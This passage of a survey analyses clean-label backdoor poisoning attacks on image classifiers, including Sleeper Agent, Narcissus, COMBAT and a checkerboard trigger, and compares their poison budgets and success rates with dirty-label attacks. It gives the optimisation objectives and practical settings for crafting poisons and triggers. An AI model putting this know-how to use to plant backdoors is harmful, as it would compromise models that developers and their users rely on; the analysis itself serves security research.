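The hidden-trigger attack does nearly as well as dirty-label poisoning only if the features stay fixed. When Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer, success was about 50% if the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% if the victim retrained the last three. The attacker must also know which pretrained network the victim will use, but does not need to know the victim's own images.

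The attack is also one-to-one, because the poisons imitate triggered images of a single class. Guo and colleagues note this of most feature-collision attacks. With 400 poisons and a 20-class model, Saha and colleagues reached a 69% success rate from a single source class but only 31% when they tried to redirect all the other classes. On a 1,000-class model, a single-source attack reached 36% with 400 poisons, 49% with 600 and 63% with 1,000. They did not run BadNets in these harder tests, so the ratio of 1.1 applies only to the two-class model.

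### Matching gradients

When a victim trains the whole network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to collide with. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) therefore crafts poisons whose loss gradient, ∇L, imitates that of a mislabelled image. This gradient determines the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters.

The attacker trains a surrogate model and calculates two losses on it. L_adv is the average loss on triggered source images when the attacker treats the target class as their correct label. L_train is the average loss on the poisons, which carry their true labels. The attacker then changes the pixels of the poisons, again by at most 16/255, to minimise

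A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ · ‖∇L_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. When the victim takes a small training step on the poisons with learning rate λ, L_adv changes by approximately

−λ·(1 − A)·‖∇L_train‖·‖∇L_adv‖

so a smaller A means that each step brings the model closer to misclassifying triggered images. The gradient ∇L_adv is the one that a dirty-label attacker would get by putting those triggered images into the training set with false labels.

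The length of the poisons' gradient, ‖∇L_train‖, also appears in this expression, but minimising A does not increase it. Souri and colleagues therefore choose the target-class images with the longest gradients as poisons. With the usual loss function, these tend to be images that are hard for the surrogate to classify, so the choice resembles the label-consistent attacker's preference for hard images.

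Sleeper Agent also retrains the surrogate four times on the poisoned data while designing the poisons, because gradients calculated on a clean model become outdated once the victim starts learning from the poisons. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 34% with neither retraining nor image selection, 59% with retraining alone, 63% with image selection alone and 85% with both.

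The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for different budgets. The surrogate and victim are both ResNet-18s, and each attack has one source class.

| Poison count | Dataset poison rate | Class poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% |

The paper labels the fourth budget "400 (0.6%)", but 400 of 50,000 images is 0.8%. If the percentage is right, the attacker used 300 images.

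Success varied widely between pairs of classes. With 500 poisons, most trials passed 95% but the average was 85%, so the attack must have done badly on a minority of pairs. Souri and colleagues point out that some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even when the trigger covers part of it. Success also depended on the perturbation bound. With 500 poisons, it fell to 63% at 12/255 and 37% at 8/255.

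The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network design, but the attack succeeds less often without that knowledge. With 500 poisons designed on one ResNet-18, the success rate was only 29% on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11. Using several surrogates of other designs, again with 500 poisons, raised the rate on unfamiliar networks to between 42% and 70%. When the designs matched, 100 poisons gave 50%, so an attacker who doesn't know the design may need several times as many. The procedure also retrains the surrogate on the entire training set, so the objection by Zeng and colleagues applies in full.

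On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Souri and colleagues reached 44% success on ResNet-18 by altering 0.05% of the training images, which they count as 500. With 250 images, success was 27%. An ImageNet class typically has about 1,300 training images, so 500 poisons take up nearly 40% of the target class. Doubling the number of poisoned images added only 17 points, so the attack could hit the 1/k ceiling before it reached 85% success. Widening the trigger from 30 to 45 pixels raised success from 44% to 50.5%.

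Souri and colleagues also tested a variant that avoids the ceiling set by the size of the target class. The alignment formula doesn't require the poisons to come from that class, so they used correctly labelled images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The success rate was 42% with 500 poisons and 67% with 1,500, compared with 85% for 500 poisons from the target class alone. The variant falls outside the usual definition of a clean-label attack, but an attacker who can alter images of every class could use it when the target class is too small to supply enough poisons.

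### Sleeper Agent against dirty-label attacks

Souri and colleagues did not run a dirty-label attack for comparison, so estimating R(s) means combining results from different papers. On their curve, 50% success takes about 100 poisons and 85% takes just under 500. The number for 85% is uncertain because the curve is nearly flat there. Going from 400 to 500 poisons adds less than four points, while the reported error is about six points either way. The true number could therefore be around 350 or well above 500.

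Two comparisons are useful for the dirty-label budget. One is the all-to-one BadNets attack in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. The other is *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which used one source class, as Sleeper Agent does, and trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes. Across the eight class pairs in the main results, 250 mislabelled images gave an average success rate of 91.5%, and 500 gave 96.0%.

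| Dirty-label attack | Poison count and ASR | R(50%) for Sleeper Agent | R(85%) for Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, Zeng and colleagues | 25 poisons, 88% | at least 4 | at least about 20 |
| Small marks, Tran and colleagues | 250 poisons, 91.5% | no useful bound | at least about 2 |

The ratios are lower bounds because both dirty-label attacks already exceeded the required success rate at the smallest budget listed. Tran and colleagues used at least 250 images in those results, so their attack might reach 85% with far fewer.

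Both comparisons are uneven in Sleeper Agent's favour, so the ratio would probably be higher in a matched test. Sleeper Agent redirects only one class, whereas BadNets redirects nine, and Saha and colleagues found that redirecting many classes is much harder with hidden triggers. Sleeper Agent's trigger at test time is also an 8×8 patch covering 6.25% of the image, far larger than the single pixels used in some attacks by Tran and colleagues.

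Sleeper Agent never shows its trigger in the training data and can change each pixel only slightly, while both dirty-label attacks use poisoned training images with visible triggers. The ratio of 20 therefore reflects the extra examples needed to hide the trigger as well as those needed to keep the labels correct. The networks and training schedules also differ, which could raise or lower the ratio.

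Even with these reservations, altering the images clearly reduces the number of poisons needed. The BadNets patch on unaltered, correctly labelled images needed about 3,500 poisons to pass a 90% success rate. Sleeper Agent reached 85% with 500, though on a narrower task, and overall accuracy stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

Clean-label attacks appear to need even fewer poisons when the trigger is visible and the model is trained without augmentation. Under those conditions, the label-consistent attack passed 50% success on half the classes with 75 poisons, fewer than Sleeper Agent's 100, even though it had to redirect nine source classes. When Souri and colleagues limited the visible change in the poisons to 16/255 and trained with augmentation, both the label-consistent and the hidden-trigger attack succeeded about 5% of the time or less with 500 poisons.

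### Imitating dirty-label training with physical objects

The resemblance between dirty-label poisons and the inputs the attacker will use later matters most when the trigger is a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses, which looks different in every photograph. In 2026, Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, set out to pack the information in such photographs into a few correctly labelled images. They choose the pixel changes δ so that

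argmin L_clean(θ; δ) ≈ argmin L_dirty(θ)

where L_clean is the loss on the altered target-class images and L_dirty is the loss on photographs of the source class with the object, falsely labelled as the target class. A model trained on the clean-label poisons should then end up with nearly the same parameters θ as one trained on the mislabelled photographs.

Solving this exactly would require following every change in δ through all of training, so Dao and colleagues try three approximations. Parameter matching adjusts the poisons so that a training step on them moves the model towards the parameters that several steps on mislabelled photographs would produce. Gradient matching uses the same cosine formula as Sleeper Agent, but with a different adversarial loss and surrogates taken from several stages of training. Feature matching brings the average features of the poisons close to those of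 the triggered photographs.

The tests covered face recognition and animal classification, with 26 to 30 poisoned images, or 10% of the target class. The victim started from a pretrained network and retrained either its last layer or all of it. The comparison attack added mislabelled photographs containing the real object to the training set.

| Trigger | Poison count | Layers retrained | Mislabelled photographs | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
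|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | last | 99.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses | 30 | all | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | 26 | last | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Fake beard | 26 | all | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | last | 89.9% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | all | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone | 30 | last | 77.9% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Phone | 30 | all | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

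On faces, almost every attack succeeds close to 100% of the time, so telling them apart would require smaller budgets. On animals, only gradient matching beats mislabelled photographs in every setting, although Dao and colleagues claim this for their approach as a whole. When the victim retrained the whole network, feature matching fell well behind, and parameter matching reached just 27% with the tennis ball and 2% with the phone.

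Taken at face value, the results for gradient matching on animals put the equal-success ratio below 1. Gradient matching clearly outperforms mislabelled photographs when the victim retrains only the last layer. When the victim retrains every layer, the lead is 2 percentage points for the tennis ball and 5 for the phone, with standard deviations of up to 5 points over three runs. In a separate series of tennis-ball tests, gradient matching reached 64.6% success with 10% of the target class poisoned and 86.1% with 20%. By interpolation, it would need about 14% of the class, or 38 images, to match the 73.0% achieved with 27 mislabelled photographs, a ratio of about 1.4.

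The clean-label attacker also has more information in this comparison. Dao and colleagues design the poisons using half of the source-class photographs that show the object, then measure success on the full set, including that half. They have 1,406 cat photographs for three objects, so if these are evenly divided, more than 200 go into designing about 30 poisons. The dirty-label attacker inserts 27 or 30 photographs and gets no benefit from the rest. The comparison would be fairer if the dirty-label attacker could select or combine mislabelled photographs from the same collection.

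Each trigger in these tests has only one pair of source and target classes, and the choice of pair can change the result greatly. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), tried gradient matching with five pairs per task. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate was 98% to 100% on faces but only 10% to 36% on animals. All five animal attacks used a cat with a tennis ball and differed only in the target animal.

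The same tests show that an attack can appear to succeed because of the pair of faces chosen. Dao and colleagues added unaltered, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses. This had no effect on four of the five pairs, but on the fifth it gave 81.5% success at 10% of the class. For that pair, the sunglasses produced the target label 26% of the time even without any such photographs in the training set, perhaps because the target person wore similar-looking eyeglasses.

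Knowing the victim's network matters even more here than for Sleeper Agent. When Dao and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class and used the tennis ball as the trigger, poisons designed on ResNet-18 had a success rate of 81.5% on that network and at most 0.4% on three others. Designing the poisons on all four networks together raised the success rate to 87–94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth.

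## Clean-label attacks that design the trigger from target-class data: Narcissus and its successors

In the label-consistent, hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks, the attacker picks a trigger in advance and then alters images so that a model will learn it. Zeng and colleagues argue that these attacks need so many poisons because an arbitrary trigger has nothing to do with the target class, so the model needs many examples to connect the two. Their own attack, Narcissus, computes a trigger that already counts as evidence for the target class. The figures below come from their 2022 preprint; the work was published at a computer-security conference in 2023.

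### How Narcissus computes its trigger

Suppose the attacker already had the victim's finished model f and wanted to target the class "airplane". The attacker would look for one pattern δ that makes the model more confident about every airplane when added to it:

δ* = argmin Σ L(f(x + δ), t), with every value of δ between −16/255 and 16/255

The sum runs over the attacker's target-class images x, L is the loss, and t is the target class. The label-consistent attacker changes each airplane image separately to raise the loss, while the Narcissus attacker applies the same change to all of them to lower the loss.

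Since the victim's model doesn't exist yet, the attacker trains a surrogate in two stages. The first stage uses public images of other classes. Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet for the attack on CIFAR-10 and a different collection of celebrity faces for the attack on PubFig, neither of which shared any classes with the dataset under attack. In the second stage, they trained the surrogate for five more rounds on images of the target class. They then computed the trigger in 1,000 gradient steps, clipping any value that exceeded the bound, and added it to randomly chosen images of the target class. At test time, they applied the trigger at three times the strength.

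The attacker therefore needs no images from the victim's other classes, which all three earlier attacks require. The attack also depends less on the network design. Across the nine pairings of surrogate and victim network that Zeng and colleagues tried, its attack success rate (ASR) was between 82% and 100%, whereas Sleeper Agent fell to about 30% on some unfamiliar networks. They attribute this to the trigger pointing towards the middle of the target class rather than across the boundary with another class. The middle depends mostly on the target-class images, which the attacker has.

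The result is more sensitive to how the attacker trains the surrogate. The ASR was 86% without the second stage, 97% with five rounds of it, and 84% with fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that after too many rounds the surrogate's loss on the target class is so low that the search for a trigger has little left to improve. They tried 20 combinations of training rounds and gradient steps, which gave ASRs from 71% to 97%, and used the best one for their main results, so the headline figure is slightly optimistic.

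Why the attack works is less clear. In the two-feature model described earlier, a poison raises the trigger's weight by λ·(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A trigger that makes an airplane look even more like an airplane raises p, so it should weaken the poison. Zeng and colleagues found that the victim's loss on their poisons is about the same as on clean images, so the poisons don't push the model unusually hard. A plausible explanation is that a small push is enough because the trigger resembles features of the class that the model is learning anyway. In one of their tests of defences, a method that searches for a backdoor and trains the model to ignore it began removing recognisable features of ordinary objects before it had removed the trigger, which fits this explanation.

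### Narcissus against earlier attacks

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Label-consistent | correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Hidden-trigger | correct | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
| Sleeper Agent | correct | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| BadNets patch | false | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |

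Zeng and colleagues gave the hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks an easier task by scoring them on a single source class, but they also used far fewer poisons than the attacks' designers had. Souri and colleagues needed 500 poisons to reach 85% success with Sleeper Agent, so its failure with 25 is unsurprising.

The comparison with dirty-label BadNets is more relevant to how many extra poisons correct labels require. On CIFAR-10, 25 correctly labelled Narcissus poisons achieve a higher success rate than 25 mislabelled BadNets poisons, so the equal-success ratio R(88%) is at most about 1. The ratio near 90% was on the order of 100 when the clean-label attacker had to use the same BadNets patch as the dirty-label attacker. On Tiny-ImageNet, 50 Narcissus poisons succeed but 50 mislabelled BadNets images fail, so R(85%) is below 1.

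By these figures, an attacker who must keep correct labels can match a standard dirty-label attack with the same number of images. The ratios no longer isolate the effect of the label, because the two attackers use different triggers, and Zeng and colleagues did not test the Narcissus trigger with false labels.

The triggers also differ in strength at test time. The BadNets patch replaces pixels outright, while the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image but changes each pixel by at most 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time. Success falls as the trigger gets fainter. With a bound of 2/255 in training, 25 poisons gave a success rate of about 31%.

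### Training the trigger and the surrogate together

Narcissus uses a surrogate trained on clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data. Huynh and colleagues tried to close this gap in their COMBAT attack by poisoning the surrogate too. They use a second network, called a generator, which takes an image and produces a faint pattern for that image, so the trigger is different each time. They then alternate between two steps. In one, they train the surrogate on the dataset with the current poisons in it. In the other, they adjust the generator to minimise

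L_attack + 0.02·L_size + 0.8·L_clean

L_attack is the surrogate's loss on triggered images with the target class as their label, and L_size measures how large the pattern is. L_clean is the loss of a separate, unpoisoned classifier on the same images with their true labels, so it penalises patterns that cause errors in that classifier.

With a bound of 10/255, COMBAT reached a 97.73% success rate on CIFAR-10, but it used 2,500 poisons, half of the target class. In the same comparison, the label-consistent attack, Sleeper Agent and SIG (whose trigger is faint wavy stripes) reached between 61% and 69%. On ten classes from ImageNet, COMBAT reached 83.78% with half of the target class poisoned.

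COMBAT can work with fewer. *Checkerboard* reports a 92.18% success rate for COMBAT with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, but only 6.08% with 20, both at a bound of 10/255. If dirty-label BadNets needs 25 to 50 poisons to reach 90%, as Zeng and colleagues' results suggest, COMBAT needs at most about 10 to 20 times as many for the same success rate. The attacker also needs labelled images of every class, because both steps run over the whole dataset.

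### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also get by with fewer poisoned images by choosing them more carefully. *Wicked Oddities* argues that dirty-label attacks work better because their poisoned images look unlike the rest of the target class. A clean-label attacker can imitate this by adding the trigger only to the most unusual images in the target class, such as airplanes photographed from an odd angle.

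To find odd images without seeing the other classes, the attacker runs the target-class images through a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of photographs. The network turns each image into a list of features. The score of an image x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the class:

s(x) = (1/k)·Σ d(x, x_i)

where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature lists, and k is 50. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. This needs no training. The next table compares it with random choice on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the victim and a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs as the source of features.

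| Trigger | 250 random images | 1,000 random images | 250 selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 30.81% | 78.28% | 90.01% |
| Blended | 28.94% | 44.26% | 47.68% |
| SIG stripes | 50.28% | 78.45% | 81.65% |

For every trigger, 250 selected images did better than 1,000 random ones, so selection cut the number of poisons needed at least fourfold. The saving was less reliable in other settings. With a VGG19 victim network, 250 selected images beat 1,000 random ones only for the BadNets patch. On a traffic-sign dataset with a fifth of the target class poisoned, the BadNets patch reached only 21% success with selected images, compared with 6% with random ones.

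The BadNets row allows a new estimate for an attack that keeps the trigger and changes only the label. If 250 selected images are enough for 90% success with correct labels, and 25 to 50 are enough with false ones, R(90%) is between 5 and 10, down from the earlier estimate of 50 to 140. Selection can't explain all of that drop, because the BadNets patch reached 31% with 250 random images in these experiments, while Huynh and colleagues got 5% with 2,500. Something else in the setup must have made the attack easier.

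*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* selects images to poison partly by their forgetting events, which occur when a model in training misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. Images with many forgetting events are hard to learn. *Wicked Oddities* traces the idea of choosing poisons this way to Xia and colleagues in 2022. The newer method also considers which classes the model mistakes the image for. It ranks an airplane mistaken at different times for a bird, a ship and a truck above one always mistaken for a bird.

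With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch had a success rate of 37% when the images were chosen at random, 72% when they were chosen by forgetting events alone, and 82% when the choice also considered the variety of mistakes. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 images each. Poisoning 100 selected images gave 80%, while poisoning 250 random images, half of the class, gave 51%. Selection matters most for datasets with many small classes, where a clean-label attacker can run out of images to poison.

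In the same paper, the attacker also combines selection with a recoloured trigger, which is stronger in the blue channel, where people notice it less. With the blended trigger and 1,250 poisons, selection alone raised the ASR from 52% to 85%, and selection with the recoloured trigger raised it to 94%. However, counting forgetting events requires training a model on all the classes, so this attacker needs much more data than one who uses Narcissus or the nearest-neighbour score.

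Both selection methods improve Narcissus, which normally poisons random images. *Wicked Oddities* reports an ASR of 13% with 25 easy images, 56% with 25 random ones and 90% with 25 hard ones. *A Set of Generalized Components* reports 96.12% with only two images. If that figure is correct, an attacker can backdoor a model trained on CIFAR-10 by altering 0.004% of the data. But the paper mentions it in only one sentence and doesn't give the result for two random images, so it isn't clear how much of the success comes from the selection.

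All three tests with 25 images use the same Narcissus trigger, so the trigger's resemblance to the target class can't be enough on its own to make the attack work. The model learns the trigger well only when the rest of the image gives weak evidence for the label, as Turner and colleagues' account predicts.

### A trigger that needs no training data

*Checkerboard* uses no surrogate. Its trigger is a fine checkerboard pattern that makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly lighter and darker across the whole image. The attacker still needs target-class images to add the pattern to, but doesn't need them to design it.

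The design starts from the idea that a trigger should stand out from the ordinary variation between images. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern δ to every image with strength α. The shift stands out most if it goes in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. A standard measure of this, the Fisher discriminant ratio, divides the squared shift by the variance in the same direction. Its largest possible value is

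(α²/2)·δᵀ·Σ⁻¹·δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies and how closely pairs of pixels vary together. An attacker without data can't calculate Σ. But neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern in which neighbours differ sharply will be unusual. The paper therefore replaces the formula with a simpler score for a pattern g whose values lie between −1 and 1:

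score(g) = a·Σ (g_i − g_j)² + b·Σ g_i²

The first sum covers all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, the second covers all pixels, and a and b are any positive numbers. No term in the first sum can exceed 4, which it reaches when one pixel is 1 and its neighbour is −1. No term in the second can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere at once:

g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v)

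where u and v are the row and column of the pixel. The only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

The proof shows that a checkerboard has the highest score, but not that a model will learn it most easily. The paper tests the second claim on CIFAR-10, with 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255 for every pattern.

| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
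| Random light and dark pixels | 4.15% |
| Checkerboard with squares two pixels wide | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard with squares one pixel wide | 95.72% |

The one-pixel checkerboard works best, but the score predicts success only roughly. Horizontal and vertical stripes have the same score on a square image, yet their success rates differ by 26 points. These runs differ only in the pattern, so the choice of trigger alone can move a clean-label attack from total failure to near-certain success.

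This result also weakens part of Zeng and colleagues' case for Narcissus. They argued that earlier clean-label attacks failed because their triggers had no connection with the target class. A checkerboard has no connection with any CIFAR-10 class, yet it works with 20 poisons. The ASR was at least 90% for each of the ten classes as the target. A clean-label trigger apparently doesn't have to resemble the target class if it is distinctive enough.

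The ASR still depends on the victim's network. With 20 poisons, it was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, the traditional design for image classifiers. On a small vision transformer, a newer design that usually needs more training data, it was only 36%, rising to 54% with 100 poisons. If the victim blurs input images strongly enough, the trigger's fine pattern disappears and the ASR on CIFAR-10 drops to almost zero. An attacker who expects blurring can use larger squares, but in the paper's tests this needed 100 poisons and still gave an ASR of only 51% to 71% at the normal trigger strength.

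The poisoning rates for the four datasets in the paper look very different depending on what the number of poisoned examples is divided by. CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces in eight classes, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Poison count | Dataset poison rate | Class poison rate | ASR | Unpoisoned-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% | 5.20% |
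| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% | 0.07% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% | 0.01% |

The abstract describes the IN-100 attack as needing "only 0.4%" of the data. The whole dataset has 129,395 images, but the target class has only 1,300, so the attacker must alter 40% of the class:

520 / 129,395 ≈ 0.4%, but 520 / 1,300 = 40%

The 1/k ceiling here is 1% of the dataset, so a budget of 0.4% uses 40% of the possible poisons. With a smaller budget of 460 poisons, or 35% of the class, the ASR was only 59%. An attacker who supplies a quarter of the images in the class would have too few for either budget. The attack on IN-100 takes less than a tenth of a second to make the poisons, but it needs a large share of the class's images.

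### Different results for the same attack

Several teams have run Narcissus on CIFAR-10, and their results hardly agree.

| Reported in | Poison count | Images poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | random | 97.36% |
| *Wicked Oddities* | 25 | random | 56.16% |
| *Checkerboard* | 20 | random | 0.53% |
| *Checkerboard* | 500 | random | 50.1% |

The experimental setup partly explains the 0.53% result. That comparison limited the Narcissus trigger to 10/255 during training instead of 16/255, and it omitted the threefold increase in trigger strength at test time. Raising the test strength by half increased the ASR only to 0.97%. The target class was also different, airplanes instead of birds.

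But these differences don't explain the last row, because there the paper followed the published settings for each earlier attack as far as they applied. Narcissus succeeded about half as often as it did for Zeng and colleagues, even with twenty times as many poisons. The 56% in *Wicked Oddities* is also hard to explain, since it is lower than the success rate for any of the 20 combinations of training settings that Zeng and colleagues tried. Researchers who propose a new attack have less reason to tune an older one, so these runs may understate what Narcissus can do, but they show that someone who follows the published method can't count on a 97% success rate.

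This makes the equal-success ratio uncertain too. Narcissus needs no more poisons than dirty-label BadNets for 88% success, according to the figures of Zeng and colleagues. But in the *Checkerboard* figures, 500 poisons are not enough for Narcissus to reach that rate, so the ratio is above 10 even if the dirty-label attack needs 50.

### How much the poison contributes

A trigger computed to look like the target class might fool even an unpoisoned classifier, because it is computed in much the same way as the adversarial perturbations in the label-consistent attack. Huynh and colleagues describe Narcissus as "quite similar to adversarial attack" for this reason. Without the L_clean term, their own generator tended to produce patterns that caused errors even in models trained on clean data.

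If that happens, the poison count is a poor measure of the backdoor. Suppose a trigger reaches 90% success on an unpoisoned model. Its equal-success budget for s = 90% is then zero, and so is the ratio R(90%), although the attacker has planted no backdoor. Measuring the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model checks for this directly.

*Checkerboard* reports this baseline for the checkerboard trigger on all four datasets, and the highest is 5.20%, on CIFAR-10. That is somewhat more than ordinary mistakes would produce, because the clean model misclassifies only about 6% of test images. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, the model labels fewer than 1% of images from other classes as airplanes. The trigger therefore makes an unpoisoned model somewhat more likely to predict "airplane", but about 90 of the 96 percentage points come from the poison.

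The evidence for Narcissus is less direct. Zeng and colleagues list clean-model ASRs below 0.5% on all three datasets, but don't state which trigger they used. If they used the Narcissus trigger at test strength, almost all of the attack's success comes from the poison. The figures don't show how much the poison contributes if they used another trigger.

Later runs of Narcissus give indirect evidence of how often its trigger works without poison. *Wicked Oddities* reports an ASR of 13% when the attacker poisoned 25 easy images. Unless those poisons somehow made the model less responsive to the trigger, the same trigger can't do much better than 13% without poison. At least three-quarters of the 56% ASR for random images, and more than four-fifths of the 90% for hard ones, would then come from the poison. In *Checkerboard*, the weaker Narcissus trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time on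 a model with 20 poisons, so its baseline there was probably near zero. Neither test used Zeng and colleagues' trigger on their own model, where the strength at test time was 48/255. A baseline at that strength would still be useful, because a stronger pattern is more likely to fool a clean model.

COMBAT's L_clean term trains the generator to avoid patterns that fool a clean classifier. Huynh and colleagues expect this to carry over to other clean classifiers of the same kind, because patterns that fool one network often fool others. The objection matters little for the selection experiments with BadNets patches. They compare selected examples with randomly chosen ones using the same trigger, so any success the patch has without poison would appear in both results.

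### Dirty-label attackers can optimise too

The claim that the gap has closed also relies on comparisons with weak dirty-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues compared their computed trigger with two unoptimised dirty-label triggers from 2017. *Checkerboard* compares its trigger only with other clean-label attacks, and *Wicked Oddities* excludes dirty-label attacks on the grounds that they are easier to detect. A dirty-label attacker could also compute a trigger or choose which images to poison, and might then need fewer than 25 poisoned images.

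The ordinary Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine detail, and a detector looking for such detail found it every time. Zeng and colleagues therefore computed a version without it by filtering the trigger at each step of the optimisation. Their comparison of this version with the smooth trigger is more even, because both triggers are optimised with the same filter. With 400 poisons on CIFAR-10, the filtered Narcissus trigger reached a success rate of 90.30% with correct labels, and the smooth trigger reached 90.13% with false labels. At this success rate, the clean-label attacker needs almost no extra poisons, even when both triggers are optimised. But the clean-label attack lowered the model's overall accuracy by about two points more, from 95.1% to 93.2%. And since Zeng and colleagues tested only one budget, either attack might reach 90% with fewer poisons.

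*A Set of Generalized Components* includes a comparison that can mislead because the clean-label attack uses a stronger trigger. The dirty-label attack, BppAttack, slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. With 1,250 poisons, false labels and control over the victim's training, it reached only 12.5%. A clean-label version reached 76.6%, but it reduces the colours much more severely in the blue channel, leaving 8 levels instead of 32. With correct labels and the original trigger, the attack reached 8.2%, slightly less than with false labels. The paper doesn't report results for the stronger trigger with false labels.

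Optimisation should help the clean-label attacker more, at least in choosing images. In the two-feature model, a mislabelled cat already raises the trigger's weight by almost λ, the most that any image can. A typical airplane raises it by only 0.05λ, but if the attacker can find one with p = 0.5, the increase is ten times as large. Picking hard images should therefore narrow the gap even if both attackers do it. The model gives no similar reason to expect that optimising the trigger helps the clean-label attacker more, since a pattern that stands out from natural images should be easy to learn on a mislabelled cat too. *Checkerboard* mentions that earlier dirty-label attacks used checkerboard patterns, but it doesn't report how many poisons they needed.

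If a trigger doesn't reach success rate s on a clean model, even the best dirty-label attack needs at least one poison, so the ratio R(s) can't be larger than the number of clean-label poisons. This limit is low on CIFAR-10. With a single poisoned image, the checkerboard trigger reached 74% on average over five runs, so R(74%) is at most 1. For 95% success, 20 images are enough, so R(95%) is at most 20. If the report of 96% with two Narcissus images is right, R(96%) is at most 2.

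On CIFAR-10, then, a better dirty-label trigger can't restore a clean-label to dirty-label ratio of 100 for these attacks, if other teams can reproduce their results. The failed attempts to reproduce Narcissus are a bigger problem for this claim than the missing dirty-label tests. On IN-100, by contrast, the clean-label attacker needs about 520 images for 84% success, and nobody has shown in the same setup how many a dirty-label attacker would need with the same pattern. The ratio would be about 10 if 50 mislabelled images were enough, and about 50 if 10 were enough.

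## How experimental setup changes the comparison: evidence from standardised tests

Researchers who ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 20 to 500 poisons reported success rates from below 1% to 97%. Success rates for older clean-label attacks vary just as much. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, traced some of this variation to particular settings. They reran four published attacks on CIFAR-10 with setups close to those in the original papers, then changed one setting at a time.

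Two of the four are the label-consistent and hidden-trigger attacks. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and make a model misclassify one image that the attacker chose in advance. All four keep correct labels, so the study can't give a ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisons, but it shows how much a clean-label attack's success depends on how the victim trains the model.

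### One change at a time

In each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly drew a test image, a target class and a set of images to poison. A backdoor attack succeeded if the victim's model assigned that one test image, with the trigger added, to the target class. They ran 100 trials for most settings, so a success rate of 86% means 86 successful trials.

The label-consistent attack originally used 500 poisons, a perturbation bound of 16/255 and a 3×3 patch in one corner, and the victim trained a small network from scratch. The hidden-trigger attack originally used 800 poisons and an 8×8 patch, and the victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network.

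| Setting | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation and normalisation | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100, then retraining on CIFAR-10 | 2% | 25% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 86% (as in the original) | 2% |
| 3×3 patch | 86% (as in the original) | 20% |
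| 5×5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| 8×8 patch | 100% | 69% (as in the original) |
| The other attack's patch, resized | 2% | 51% |

For the label-consistent attack, augmentation does the most damage. Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in a single corner, where augmentation disrupts it, instead of using the four-corner version by Turner and colleagues. The 1% therefore reflects the position of the patch more than the idea of making images harder to recognise. The result still matters in practice because few victims would train without augmentation, which raised the accuracy of a clean ResNet-18 from 87% to 95% in the same experiments.

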